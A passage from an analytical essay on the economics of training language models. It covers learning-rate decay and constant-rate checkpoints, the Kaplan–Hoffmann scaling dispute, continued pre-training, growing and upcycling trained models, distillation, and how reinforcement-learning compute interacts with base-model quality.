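The final learning-rate decay lowers the loss by a surprising amount. In the small models of *IMU-1* (2026), the loss without any decay was 2.0% higher than with a cosine schedule, and a decay over 20% of the run closed the gap. A decay over 10% of the run did worse than no decay, which suggests that single runs are noisy. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a steady improvement of 2.45% from decay in models that produce text by refining many words at once.

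Two per cent of Chinchilla's predicted loss is about 0.04, a quarter of its excess loss. If the same percentage applied to a model 3.3 times Chinchilla's size, that model without its final decay would match the finished Chinchilla only after about five times Chinchilla's compute, compared with 1.4 times under the formula alone. With a gap of 2.45%, it would take about eight times. These estimates are sensitive to the percentage, which comes from models trained with thousands of times less compute. Still, they suggest that an unfinished checkpoint becomes useful somewhere past the middle of a ten-unit run.

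### Finishing a copy and continuing the original

With a constant learning rate, the developer doesn't have to decide the length of the run in advance. It can copy the model at any point, put the copy through the decay stage to get a finished model fit for release, and keep training the original at the constant rate.

Finishing an interim model takes little extra compute. To finish the larger model in the example at 4.5 units, the developer would branch off at 3.6 units and use the last 0.9, or 20% of the shortened run, to decay the learning rate. The original run can't use that 0.9, so the interim model adds about 9% to a run of ten units. A shorter decay would add less. The developer has to keep the checkpoint from before the decay, because continuing from the finished copy brings back the problem of raising the learning rate again.

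Production runs now use the schedule for this reason. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of models tested in Japanese and English, says the team chose it because the final token budget might change during a long programme and because they wanted to compare checkpoints at several lengths. In a trial of about two trillion tokens, long decays beat cosine on loss and on the tests in both languages. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) lists DeepSeek and Kimi, two Chinese developers, as users of the schedule. That study examines how long the warm-up should be for runs of different lengths, so even this schedule may need some planning.

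The flexibility makes large runs less risky. It doesn't move the crossover, because a finished copy at two units has still been trained on too few tokens for its size.

### What researchers can read from unfinished checkpoints

A constant learning rate also reduces the compute needed to fit scaling laws, since one long run can replace several short ones. Hägele's team estimated that the Chinchilla experiments would have needed 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 5.6 × 10²³ if each model size had been trained in one long run, with a separate decay for each training length. Some researchers leave out the decay. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) keeps the rate constant to the end so that the loss at different points of one run is comparable, although this makes the loss higher.

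If decay lowers every model's loss by the same percentage, leaving it out doesn't change the best model size for a given budget, because multiplying a curve by a constant doesn't move its lowest point. Leaving it out does change the absolute loss and any comparison between a model that has been through the decay and one that hasn't.

This matters for the disagreement between Kaplan and Hoffmann, which Hoffmann's team attributed partly to Kaplan's mismatched schedule. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested that explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by reproducing Kaplan's 2020 result and then changing one thing at a time, in more than 900 runs with models of up to 901 million parameters. The table gives the exponent a in the rule that the best model size grows with compute C as C^a, and the size each version of the rule recommends for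 Chinchilla's compute.

| Change, added to the ones above it | Exponent for model size | Best size at Chinchilla's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup, reproduced | 0.835 | 3 trillion |
| Count the compute of the output layer | 0.706 | 787 billion |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.602 | 292 billion |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 183 billion |
| Tune the optimiser and batch size for each model size, with no decay | 0.497 | 77 billion |

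The output layer turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token. It takes up a large part of the compute in small models, so leaving it out made them seem to need less compute than they did. Kaplan's warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens, longer than the best run for some of the small models, which therefore needed extra tokens to get through it. The batch size, the number of tokens processed between weight adjustments, was so large that small models got only a few hundred adjustments.

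Matching the decay to each run moved the exponent by only 0.03, though Hoffmann's team expected this change to matter most. The last row has no decay and agrees with Chinchilla almost exactly. Hoffmann's team was right that a run without decay ends with a higher loss, and Porian and colleagues found that this penalty grew with compute, but it wasn't the reason for the different advice. The largest budgets Porian and colleagues used were far below Hoffmann's, though the output layer and the warm-up matter less at larger scale.

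Rotaru (2026), in *Neurograf v1*, used checkpoints in a riskier way. Neurograf is a family of Romanian language models with 160 million to six billion parameters, all trained on the same 131 billion tokens. At each of 20 compute budgets, Rotaru took each model's loss from its nearest checkpoints, fitted a parabola and read off the best size. The best size grew as compute to the power 0.423. By that rule, a model given ten times the compute should be 2.6 times as large, compared with 3.2 times under Hoffmann's rule, so Rotaru's result would favour training longer.

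These runs did end with a learning-rate decay, so at any one budget the models were at different points in their schedules. By the 6ND estimate, at the highest budget of 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was 92% of the way through its run and may already have begun its decay, while the 3.2-billion-parameter model was at 44% and still at its full learning rate. Starting the decay earlier lowers the smaller model's loss, which lowers the estimate of the best size. Rotaru acknowledges this problem but hasn't measured its effect, and notes that the best sizes at the highest budgets do fall below the fitted line.

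The same estimate has another weakness. The two smallest models had finished training by about 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so fits beyond that point used only three models, and a parabola can always be drawn exactly through three points. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* examines errors in parabola fits of this kind. The low exponent could also be partly real, since Hoffmann's team saw signs that the best size grows more slowly at larger budgets. But 0.423 is weak evidence for keeping models small, and the runs with a constant rate and tuned settings suggest an exponent of about 0.5.

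### Teaching, generating data and reinforcement learning

Once a larger model is finished and better than its predecessor, the developer can do more with it than serve it to users. Neurograf gives one example of what size adds. Its finished models, from smallest to largest, scored 35.9%, 42.2%, 51.6%, 61.4% and 65.0% on 1,000 questions from the Romanian edition of *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire*. The smallest model was trained on 791 tokens per parameter, about 40 times the usual amount, yet its score leveled off early and then fluctuated between 34% and 38%. The largest model used about 36 times as much compute, so the comparison is not at equal compute, but it does suggest that a small model can't keep gaining facts indefinitely from more training on the same kind of text.

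Distillation passes some of a large model's ability to a smaller one. In the original form, the small model (the student) learns to copy the probabilities that the large one (the teacher) assigns to every possible next token. These carry more information than the single token that came next. In a looser and very common form, the teacher writes text and the student trains on it. This requires only the teacher's outputs, so a developer can use a teacher that someone else built.

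Neurograf is a documented case of the looser form. Rotaru collected about 100,000 topics from the addresses of Romanian web pages and expanded them. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, then used them to write questions, instructions and answers in Romanian. Rotaru used the resulting 178,502 entries, with about 400,000 conversational turns, to turn the three larger base models into assistants. The same material supplied 1.2 million text pairs for training two small models that measure similarity of meaning.

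One teacher thus supplied training data for five models, the largest nominally a twentieth of its size. These figures measure how much data the teacher supplied, not how much better the students became. Measuring the improvement would require a comparison with the same base models trained on data from another source. Reusing a teacher this way can make a large model worth training even if few people use it directly, because the cost is spread over every smaller model that learns from it. Rotaru paid none of that cost, so part of the value of a finished large model can go to people other than its developer.

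A larger model can also serve as the base for reinforcement learning. Because the model learns from its own attempts, it makes no progress on a problem it never solves. If a base model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 tries, the developer needs about 1,000 attempts to get one success to reinforce. With a better base that solves it once in 100 tries, the developer needs about 100. If attempts are equally long, each one by a model 3.3 times as large uses about 3.3 times as much compute, so the larger base saves compute only on problems where its success rate is more than 3.3 times the smaller model's. That is plausible for problems at the edge of the smaller model's ability and unlikely for ones it already solves half the time. Loss formulas don't measure how often developers face the harder problems, and released models such as GPT-4.5 are better evidence.

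## Continuing or enlarging a trained model

The break-even point calculated earlier, about 3.9 times the original compute, assumed that an old model learns from new tokens as quickly as a fresh one. The estimate of when a larger model overtakes a smaller one assumed that the larger model starts from random parameters. But an old model may learn more slowly, and a developer can build a larger model out of a smaller one.

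### Restarting a finished run

To continue pre-training, a developer loads the parameters from a checkpoint and usually the optimiser's state as well. Most optimisers set the size of each update using two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. A gradient measures how much the loss would change if the parameter moved slightly. The developer then has to choose a learning rate and the text for the new run.

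Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues (2024) tested these choices at NVIDIA in *Reuse, Don't Retrain*. They took a 15-billion-parameter model already trained on eight trillion tokens, more than 500 per parameter, and trained it on another 300 billion. Loading the optimiser's state rather than resetting it made almost no difference to the result.

The learning rate mattered more. The first run had lowered it to a tenth of its peak. The best schedule for the second run started at that low value and fell along a cosine curve to a hundredth of that value. The team also tried raising the rate before lowering it, in one case to only 1.5 times the starting value, and every such run scored lower.

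Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, found the opposite. In their tests with a model of 0.1 billion parameters, returning the learning rate to its peak gave better results than holding it at the low final value of the first run. Parmar's team had added only 4% more tokens, nearly all from familiar sources, while Liew and Kato trained their model on a new kind of text, sometimes for as long as the first run or longer. A long run that teaches a model something new probably has to change its parameters more than a short run that refines what it has already learned.

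Parmar's team got most of its improvement from its choice of training text. The scores below are averages over four tests of general knowledge, common sense, programming, and mathematics in three languages.

| Training after the first eight trillion tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 48.9 |
| 300 billion tokens of the original mixture | 51.5 |
| 300 billion tokens, with question-and-answer text throughout | 53.4 |
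| 300 billion tokens, with question-and-answer text only in the last 50 billion | 54.3 |
| Full recipe, 100 billion tokens | 55.0 |
| Full recipe, 300 billion tokens | 56.1 |
| Full recipe, one trillion tokens | 56.8 |

The full recipe starts with a mixture close to the original but with more weight on high-quality sources. When the learning rate has fallen to a fifth of its starting value, it switches to a mixture with question-and-answer text and more material in the model's weak areas. At 300 billion tokens it scored 56.1, 9% above the 51.5 from continuing on the original data.

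Very little of this gain comes from the amount of training. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, 300 billion more tokens should remove only about 0.3% of such a model's excess loss. Even the 2.6 points from continuing on the original mixture probably come more from lowering the learning rate further, since the first run stopped its decay at a tenth of the peak. The question-and-answer set held just 2.8 billion tokens. The first 100 billion tokens of the recipe added 6.1 points, the next 200 billion added 1.1, and the following 700 billion added 0.7.

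The 9% is also generous, since the team chose each part of the recipe by its score on the same four tests. Despite the paper's title, its experiments only compare ways of continuing a trained model, and don't include a new model trained from scratch with the same compute and the better data.

Continued training can make a model worse at things it could already do. Each update lowers the loss on the current text by changing parameters that also hold what the model learned from earlier text. Skills that the new text doesn't exercise therefore fade, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is replay, mixing some of the old training text into the new.

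In *Kanana* (2025), a report on its Korean and English models, the South Korean company Kakao trained Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 25 billion more tokens, half Korean and half English. The model's score on a test of Korean knowledge rose from 61 to between 70 and 76. Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in English, fell from 65.1 to between 63.5 and 64.2 when the English half was a random sample of web text, but stayed between 64.8 and 65.4 when the English half was high-quality text.

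### Making a trained model larger

Developers have several ways to set the added parameters so that the larger network keeps the small one's skill.

Adding layers is the simplest way to enlarge a trained model. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to its input, so a new layer whose result is zero doesn't change the model's output. *Staged Training for Transformer Language Models* (Shen, Walsh and colleagues, 2022) doubled the depth of a model by inserting such a layer after every old one. A cruder method, stacking, copies all the layers and places the copy on top of the original. A stacked model starts with a higher loss than the small one had, because the copied layers receive input they never trained on, but in practice it recovers and learns quickly.

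Widening a model lengthens the list of numbers that passes from one layer to the next. If the list doubles, each layer receives its old input x twice. One method, called HyperCloning, splits the old weights W into two halves and adds random noise η to one and subtracts it from the other:

(W/2 + η)x + (W/2 − η)x = Wx

Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters in each layer. The noise added to the two halves cancels, so the output does not change at first. Without the noise, the halves would be exact copies, receive the same updates and stay identical, which would waste the extra width.

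Shen and colleagues wanted the enlarged model to preserve the original model's output and also to learn as fast as a model of the same size trained from scratch. They therefore enlarged the optimiser's running averages along with the parameters, and set the learning rate to the value that a from-scratch model would have had on reaching the same loss. Training became unstable when they reset the averages to zero or restarted the learning-rate schedule. Parmar found that the optimiser's state hardly matters, but Parmar's model kept its size and restarted at a low learning rate, where a badly estimated average does less harm.

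Shen's team tested the method on two models of the GPT-2 type, the larger with 768 million parameters. In their summary they report saving 5–30% of the compute, though individual results range from about 4% to 37%. Most of that variation depends on how long the final model trained. When they doubled the depth of a small model twice on the way to the larger target, they saved 30% of the compute of a 5,000-step run, 14.5% of a 10,000-step run and 10.4% of a 14,000-step run. Each saving is equivalent to 1,450–1,500 steps, so the enlarged model's head start was nearly constant and made up a smaller share of a longer run.

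Even the longest of these runs used fewer than ten tokens per parameter, which is short by later standards. Hoffmann's team recommended 20. At that ratio, the run would take about 29,000 steps, and the same head start would save only about 5%.

The loss formula gives a similar result. In the earlier example, a new model 3.3 times the size of a compute-optimal one needed about 1.4 units of compute to match it, where one unit is the compute used to train the old model. A perfect enlargement would save a developer who already had the smaller model those 1.4 units, or 14% of the ten-unit run that suits the larger one. A model ten times as large needs 2.9 units to match the old one, but the run that suits it takes about 90 units, so the saving falls to 3%. Enlarging a trained model is therefore most useful when the increase in size is modest. It saves little on the large jumps in size that fast-growing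 budgets allow, and there a failed enlargement could waste more compute than a successful one saves.

Kakao tried a modest enlargement at a larger scale. It pre-trained models of eight billion and 26.8 billion parameters on three trillion tokens, then added layers to bring them to 9.8 billion and 32.5 billion and trained each on another 200 billion tokens. The average score over six tests rose from 57.4 to 60.1 for the smaller model and from 67.0 to 69.2 for the larger.

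*Kanana* reports saving 11.06% of the compute needed to train the two enlarged models from scratch. The 6ND formula gives exactly that number if each from-scratch model trains on three trillion tokens, so the figure seems to be a compute calculation, not a measured comparison of quality. The reported scores also compare each enlarged model with a smaller one that had not trained on the extra 200 billion tokens. Training on those tokens would probably have produced some of the gain without any new layers.

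### From a dense model to a mixture of experts

Developers can also turn an ordinary, or dense, model into a mixture of experts. About three-quarters of a dense model's parameters are in its feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model has several of these blocks, called experts, in each layer, and a small router sends each token to one or two of them.

The conversion, known as upcycling, copies the trained feed-forward block into every expert and gives the router random parameters. The experts start identical, so the output is the same wherever the router sends a token. With eight experts and two active for each token, the new model has 6.25 times as many parameters as the dense one but needs 1.75 times as much compute per token.

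In *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Liew, Kato and Takase (2025) measured when upcycling beats training a mixture of experts from scratch. They used dense models with up to one billion parameters and varied the number of training tokens before and after the conversion. When the dense model had been trained longer, the mixture of experts started with a lower loss but improved more slowly. They attribute the slower improvement to the copied experts already being close to the best values for a dense model, which makes it hard for them to grow apart and specialise.

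They also estimated the number of tokens beyond which training from scratch is more efficient. Their formula gives about four billion tokens for a dense model of one billion parameters, and fewer for larger ones. At seven billion parameters it gives about 1.2 billion, a tiny fraction of the tokens in a modern pre-training run.

That threshold is hard to reconcile with experience at larger scale. In their later paper, Liew and Kato describe a dense model trained on two trillion tokens, then upcycled and trained on another 400 billion, that matched a mixture of experts trained from scratch on 2.4 trillion. The conversion was still helping at 400 billion tokens, hundreds of times the threshold. The law may be right about the slowdown but give the wrong threshold for models far larger than those it was derived from.

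### Why a heavily trained base gains less

Liew and Kato then asked whether the same slowdown affects dense models. They ran more than 450 experiments on models with 15 million to one billion parameters. They first trained a base model on web text for D1 tokens. They then trained it for another D2 tokens, either at the same size on code or mathematics, or on the same web text after enlarging it, usually to twice its size.

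One formula described the final loss in all of these cases:

L = A · D1^(−α1) · D2^(−α2 + α3·log D1) + E

A, E and the three α's are positive constants, and log is the natural logarithm. For a given base model, D1 is fixed and the formula becomes an ordinary power law in D2. More first-stage training makes A · D1^(−α1) smaller, so the second stage starts from a lower loss. It also brings the exponent of D2 closer to zero, so the loss falls more slowly as D2 grows.

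Liew and Kato's fit for stacked models of all sizes gives α2 = 0.119 and α3 = 0.003. For a base trained on one billion tokens, the exponent of D2, the number of second-stage tokens, is about 0.057, so doubling D2 removes 3.9% of the token-dependent part of the loss. For a base trained on 100 billion tokens, the exponent is 0.043 and the same doubling removes 2.9%. These values are rough because the published α3 has only one significant digit.

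Liew and Kato compared their formula with several others by leaving out one measurement at a time, fitting each formula to the rest and predicting the missing value. The table gives the typical error, in thousandths, for a base model with 0.1 billion parameters.

| Formula | Same size, continued on code | Stacked to twice the size |
|---|---|---|
| Liew and Kato's formula | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| The same without the α3 term | 2.1 | 7.8 |
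| Separate terms for D1 and D2, added together | 3.9 | 10.3 |
| A mixture of the two above | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| One continuous run of D1 + D2 tokens | 21 | 25 |

The α3 term, which links the two stages, cuts the error by a quarter for code and by almost two-thirds for stacking. It also improves the fit when a quarter of the second-stage text is replayed from the first stage, and when the base model comes from the constant-learning-rate part of its run, before any decay. Because of this last result, raising the learning rate again can't be the whole cause of the slowdown.

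The bottom row uses the assumption behind the earlier break-even calculation, that the old and new tokens can be added together. That assumption fails badly in both columns, but the kind of text changed in one and the size of the model changed in the other. Liew and Kato did not study a model that keeps both its size and its data, though they expect the formula for one continuous run to hold in that case. Their results therefore don't overturn the break-even for a developer who only extends a run, but they suggest it is too favourable to one who changes the data or enlarges the model.

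A smaller exponent doesn't mean that first-stage training does harm. The largest growth experiment, from 0.5 billion to one billion parameters, compared a base trained on 9 billion tokens with one trained on 74 billion. After 148 billion second-stage tokens, the model grown from the longer-trained base had a loss 0.008 lower than the other. After 258 billion tokens its lead had shrunk to 0.004, still larger than the estimated noise of 0.0012 to 0.0016.

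Taken literally, the formula also predicts that the lightly trained base eventually performs better. The curves for all values of D1 should cross where D1 has no effect, at D2 = e^(α1/α3). With the published constants for stacking, that is about four trillion tokens. But rounding in α3 alone allows anything from about 60 billion to more than 1,000 trillion, so the prediction has almost no practical use.

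Liew and Kato looked for the crossing by doubling a 15-million-parameter model and training it for up to 28 billion tokens, or nearly 2,000 tokens per parameter of the base model. At that point the differences between bases were about as large as those between runs with different random seeds. They found no clear crossing in the larger experiment either, and they consider the question open.

There is better evidence for a different crossing, between a grown model and one trained from scratch. The one-billion-parameter model grown from 0.5 billion at first did better than a from-scratch model of the same size, whichever base it came from. With more tokens its loss levelled off, and the from-scratch model overtook it. This comparison counts only second-stage tokens, so the grown model fell behind even with the benefit of all the compute used to train its base. Under perfect growth, as Shen's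 team defined it, the from-scratch model would never overtake the grown one at equal tokens.

The two studies' results may differ because they enlarged their models at different stages of training. Shen's team grew each model while its loss was still falling fast, and found that growing it too late reduced the savings. Many of Liew and Kato's base models had trained far longer. The studies also measured success differently, since Shen's team stopped soon after training became inefficient, and Liew and Kato kept going.

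Liew and Kato also calculated a threshold for larger models, where a base and its grown successor train on the same number of tokens. They estimated that for a base of 100 billion parameters, training from scratch becomes more efficient at 13 trillion tokens. The same formula gives a threshold on the order of 100 trillion tokens for the 0.5-billion-parameter base, although no run at that size went beyond 258 billion. The calculation differs from the direct comparison because it lets the base's training grow too, but the two results are still far apart, so the 13 trillion figure is best treated as a guess.

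Heavily trained bases had larger gradients in the second stage than lightly trained ones. Liew and Kato suggest that long training leaves the parameters in a steep region, where small changes have large effects and further progress is harder. This is a partial explanation at best, since larger gradients could accompany the slowdown without causing it. The overall size of the parameters and the variability of the loss showed no clear relationship with the length of the first stage. Liew and Kato already used gradient clipping, a standard technique that caps the size of updates, but it did not prevent the slowdown.

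Liew and Kato's study was small. They estimate that the whole project took about 3,000 processor-hours, compared with more than a million for the main pre-training of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The effect went in the same direction with every method they tried, which is good evidence that it is real, but its size in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters is unknown.

Liew and Kato connect their result to work by Springer and colleagues (2025), who found that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune. Gadre and colleagues had left open how much of the benefit of overtraining survives post-training, and this finding suggests that a base model that looks slightly better after a longer run could become a worse product.

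### The same size or a larger one, at equal compute

Liew and Kato compared grown models with from-scratch ones. Glocker, Kukk and colleagues (2025), in *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality*, compared grown models with models that kept their size. They trained a base model of 180 million parameters on code and English, then adapted it to twelve other languages, from Swedish and Persian to Northern Sámi. They used three routes:

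- continue training the 180-million-parameter model on the new language
- widen it to 572 million parameters, then train it on the new language
- widen it, finish its English training at the larger size, then train it on the new language.

Each route used the same text, and the compute totals included training the base model. On the same amount of text, the larger models generally did better, mainly on a test that used whole paragraphs, while grammar tests showed little difference between sizes. The larger models did not do better in some of the languages with the least text. The Northern Sámi, Shona and Zulu models trained on between 0.4 and 1.2 billion tokens, too few for a newly widened model to make use of its new parameters.

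At equal compute, the same-size model led at first because it could process about three times as many tokens. When the team trained on all twelve languages together, two wider models overtook it. The one widened just before training on the new languages did so about halfway through, and the one that had finished its English training at the larger size did so by the end. The two wider models reached about the same final scores, but widening just before the new languages used about 10²⁰ fewer operations. For single languages, keeping the model small was generally the better use of compute, and widening was better only where there was plenty of text.

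This agrees with the loss formula's prediction for an already overtrained model. The base had processed about 1,000 tokens per parameter, so most of its excess loss came from its small size. Even so, the larger model needed a long run to outperform the small one. Size also affected how much English the models forgot. All the multilingual models forgot some, and the one that stayed small forgot the most, even though every model trained on some replayed English text.

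Glocker and colleagues found that enlarging a model worked better than continuing to train it only in some conditions. They did not train a 572-million-parameter model from scratch on the same text, so their results don't show whether enlarging beats starting again. They also studied only very small models.

### A model rebuilt while it trained

OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system that OpenAI altered by "surgery" throughout its training, is a rare case with a direct test of how much compute starting again would have taken. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* puts its training compute at 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, so the total is about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP. The system trained on 180 days between June 2018 and April 2019.

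The team changed the system about once every two weeks. Some changes improved the network or the training method, some let it handle more of the game, and some kept up with new versions of Dota 2. The last version change came eight days before the match against the world champions, which left no time to train a new system.

To test the method, OpenAI then trained a second system, Rerun, from random parameters with the final design, without the long chain of altered models that had led to OpenAI Five. Rerun used about 20% of OpenAI Five's compute, or roughly 150 petaflop/s-days, and won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

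The ratio of five to one overstates the extra compute that surgery used, however. OpenAI Five's total includes months of training under earlier designs, which the team had to try before it could arrive at the final one. The realistic alternative to surgery was to restart training after each change. Twenty fresh runs, each with as much compute as Rerun, would have used about 3,000 petaflop/s-days, four times OpenAI Five's total, although the team could have stopped some of the early runs before they reached full skill.

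It is less clear why Rerun reached a higher final skill. The altered network may have become harder to improve, as Liew and Kato found with heavily trained language models, or Rerun may simply have benefited from good settings from the start. Either way, reusing the trained network made sense for OpenAI while the design changed every two weeks, but not once the design was fixed and there was time for a full run.

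## Reinforcement learning and new base models in released systems

OpenAI Five learned by playing, so training the same network for longer meant more games. Language models learned mainly from text until late 2024. Since then, developers that trained an old base model further have often spent the extra compute on reinforcement learning. The loss formula can't predict the gain from this, because it describes how well a model predicts text and has no term for practice on problems.

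### Why the extra compute went into reinforcement learning

At the end of 2024, larger pre-training runs looked like a poor investment. In *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, Lee (2024) noted that Anthropic had stopped giving a release date for Claude 3.5 Opus and that Google had gone more than a year without a new model of its largest size. News reports attributed this to disappointing training runs. OpenAI's Orion, later released as GPT-4.5, improved on earlier models by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, instead reported that Claude 3.5 Opus performed well but that Anthropic kept it in-house to produce training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lee thought both explanations could be true, since a company with a dramatically better model would probably have sold it, even at a high price.

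Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers offered another use for the compute. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), works in rounds. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, often 16, and a program gives each attempt a reward of one if the answer is right and zero if it is wrong. The method then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

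advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four of 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

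Reinforcement learning needs a steady supply of problems with checkable answers rather than new text, and developers have to build or buy most of them. In the SemiAnalysis article *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) report that a copy of a website for a model to practise on often costs about $20,000, and that DeepSeek extracted 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

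Reinforcement learning also used very little compute at first. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found methods that made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. The table shows how much compute each tripling takes for a developer that starts with 100 units of pre-training and one unit of post-training. Its figures are calculated from Epoch AI's ratio and are not a published result.

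| Post-training compute | Total training compute | Rise in the total from tripling post-training again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 2% |
| 3 | 103 | 6% |
| 9 | 109 | 17% |
| 27 | 127 | 43% |
| 81 | 181 | 90% |
| 243 | 343 | 142% |

At the start, tripling pre-training would have raised the total by 198%, about 100 times as much as tripling post-training. That advantage disappears as post-training grows. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can scale post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would catch up with pre-training in eight months.

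Companies used up the advantage at different speeds. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, used 100,000 processor-hours of reinforcement learning, equal to 3.75% of its pre-training compute. Kourabi and Patel put the share at around 5% for Alibaba's Qwen models and probably below 5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch. A chart xAI showed when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested the model's reinforcement learning had already used about as much compute as its pre-training.

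### Whether the gains level off

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 processor-hours measuring how performance grows with this kind of training. They trained models on mathematics problems and tracked the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, on 1,000 problems they had held back. An S-shaped curve fitted the results:

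R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C is the reinforcement-learning compute, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The best training recipe the team compared had a B of about 2. With that value, a model has made 80% of its possible gain at twice C_mid, 94% at four times and 99% at ten times. A tenfold increase in compute can therefore raise the pass rate a lot or hardly at all, depending on where the model is on its curve.

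The team tested the curve on a model with eight billion parameters. They fitted it to the first 50,000 processor-hours of training, then trained for another 50,000, and the results closely followed the prediction. With their best recipe, the fitted curve had a ceiling at a pass rate of 0.61.

That ceiling depends on the training recipe as well as the model. In an earlier version of the recipe, computing the network's final layer at higher precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs of one recipe differed by only about 0.02. Larger batches and longer reasoning also raised it. A forecaster who treats today's ceiling as fixed by the base model will therefore underestimate the gains still available from better training methods.

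Other developers report no ceiling so far. Meta found that the pass rate of its Muse Spark model rose log-linearly with reinforcement-learning steps, so each tenfold increase in steps added about the same number of points. The model's accuracy on tasks outside the training set also rose smoothly. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) likewise describes long, log-linear improvement. These are the companies' accounts of their own models. The results need not conflict with an S-shaped curve, because the middle of such a curve is almost straight when compute is on a logarithmic scale.

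In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, one on 48,000 mathematics problems and the other on those plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both a straight line and an S-shaped curve to each copy's scores over the first 200 steps, then continued training to 350 steps, which nearly doubled the compute. Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, the scores of the copy trained only on mathematics stayed close to the straight line, while those of the other copy levelled off and the straight line increasingly overestimated them. A good fit to early training is therefore weak evidence of how near a model is to its ceiling.

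The team also found that after the extra training on mathematics, the model more often solved a problem on a single attempt, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts often fell, especially in mathematics. Both measures rose on BoxNet, a puzzle task that the base model almost never solved. The single-attempt rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

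Across 240 questions, the average number of strategies the model used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of its answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies may not be new, since 16 answers could easily miss one that the base model uses once in 100 tries. This evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at things its base could already do occasionally, so the base still matters a great deal.

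### What a better base adds

Two models can gain very different amounts from the same amount of reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues also trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, about twice the size of their dense model. It outperformed the smaller model with one-sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, and its performance ceiling was much higher. The comparison leaves out the compute used to pre-train the larger model, and the two models differed in design as well as size, so size may not explain all of the difference.

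Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, isolated size better by using one family, Qwen2.5, with models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They described the share of problems a model gets wrong, L, with the formula

log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

where E(N) is a constant for each model size and k(N) is the rate at which practice reduces errors. Larger models learned faster per unit of compute, but k(N) levelled off beyond about 32 billion parameters. At equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion one at first, because each of its training steps was cheaper. The same pattern appeared in Meta's Llama 3 models. Practice on mathematics barely helped with code or science questions, and it made the larger models worse at a logic puzzle.

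The effect of longer pre-training is harder to measure, because a full set of experiments on large models would be very expensive. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess instead. They pre-trained models of five million to one billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model was rewarded only if it found every move of the solution.

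Across 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning, a model's pre-training loss predicted how well it would do after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models pre-trained on more tokens also improved faster. The points gained from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens.

The researchers then worked out how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. When total compute is small, nearly all of it should go to pre-training, because reinforcement learning does little for a weak model. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. On an easier measure, which counts a puzzle as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, reinforcement learning added little to the larger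 models, and more pre-training was often the better use of compute.

A one-billion-parameter language model tested on mathematics showed the same pattern. Checkpoints from later in its pre-training run scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning and improved faster. The run went up to 200 billion tokens, or 200 per parameter, which made the last checkpoint about as overtrained as the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Liew and Kato found that heavily trained base models gain less from further training on text, but at this scale they still gained more from reinforcement learning.

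The models are tiny and play only chess, so the 32% figure is not a guide for a large developer. For forecasts, the important finding is that pre-training and reinforcement learning strengthen each other. A developer that keeps applying reinforcement learning to one base model gives up the faster improvement a better base would allow.

### The price of going further

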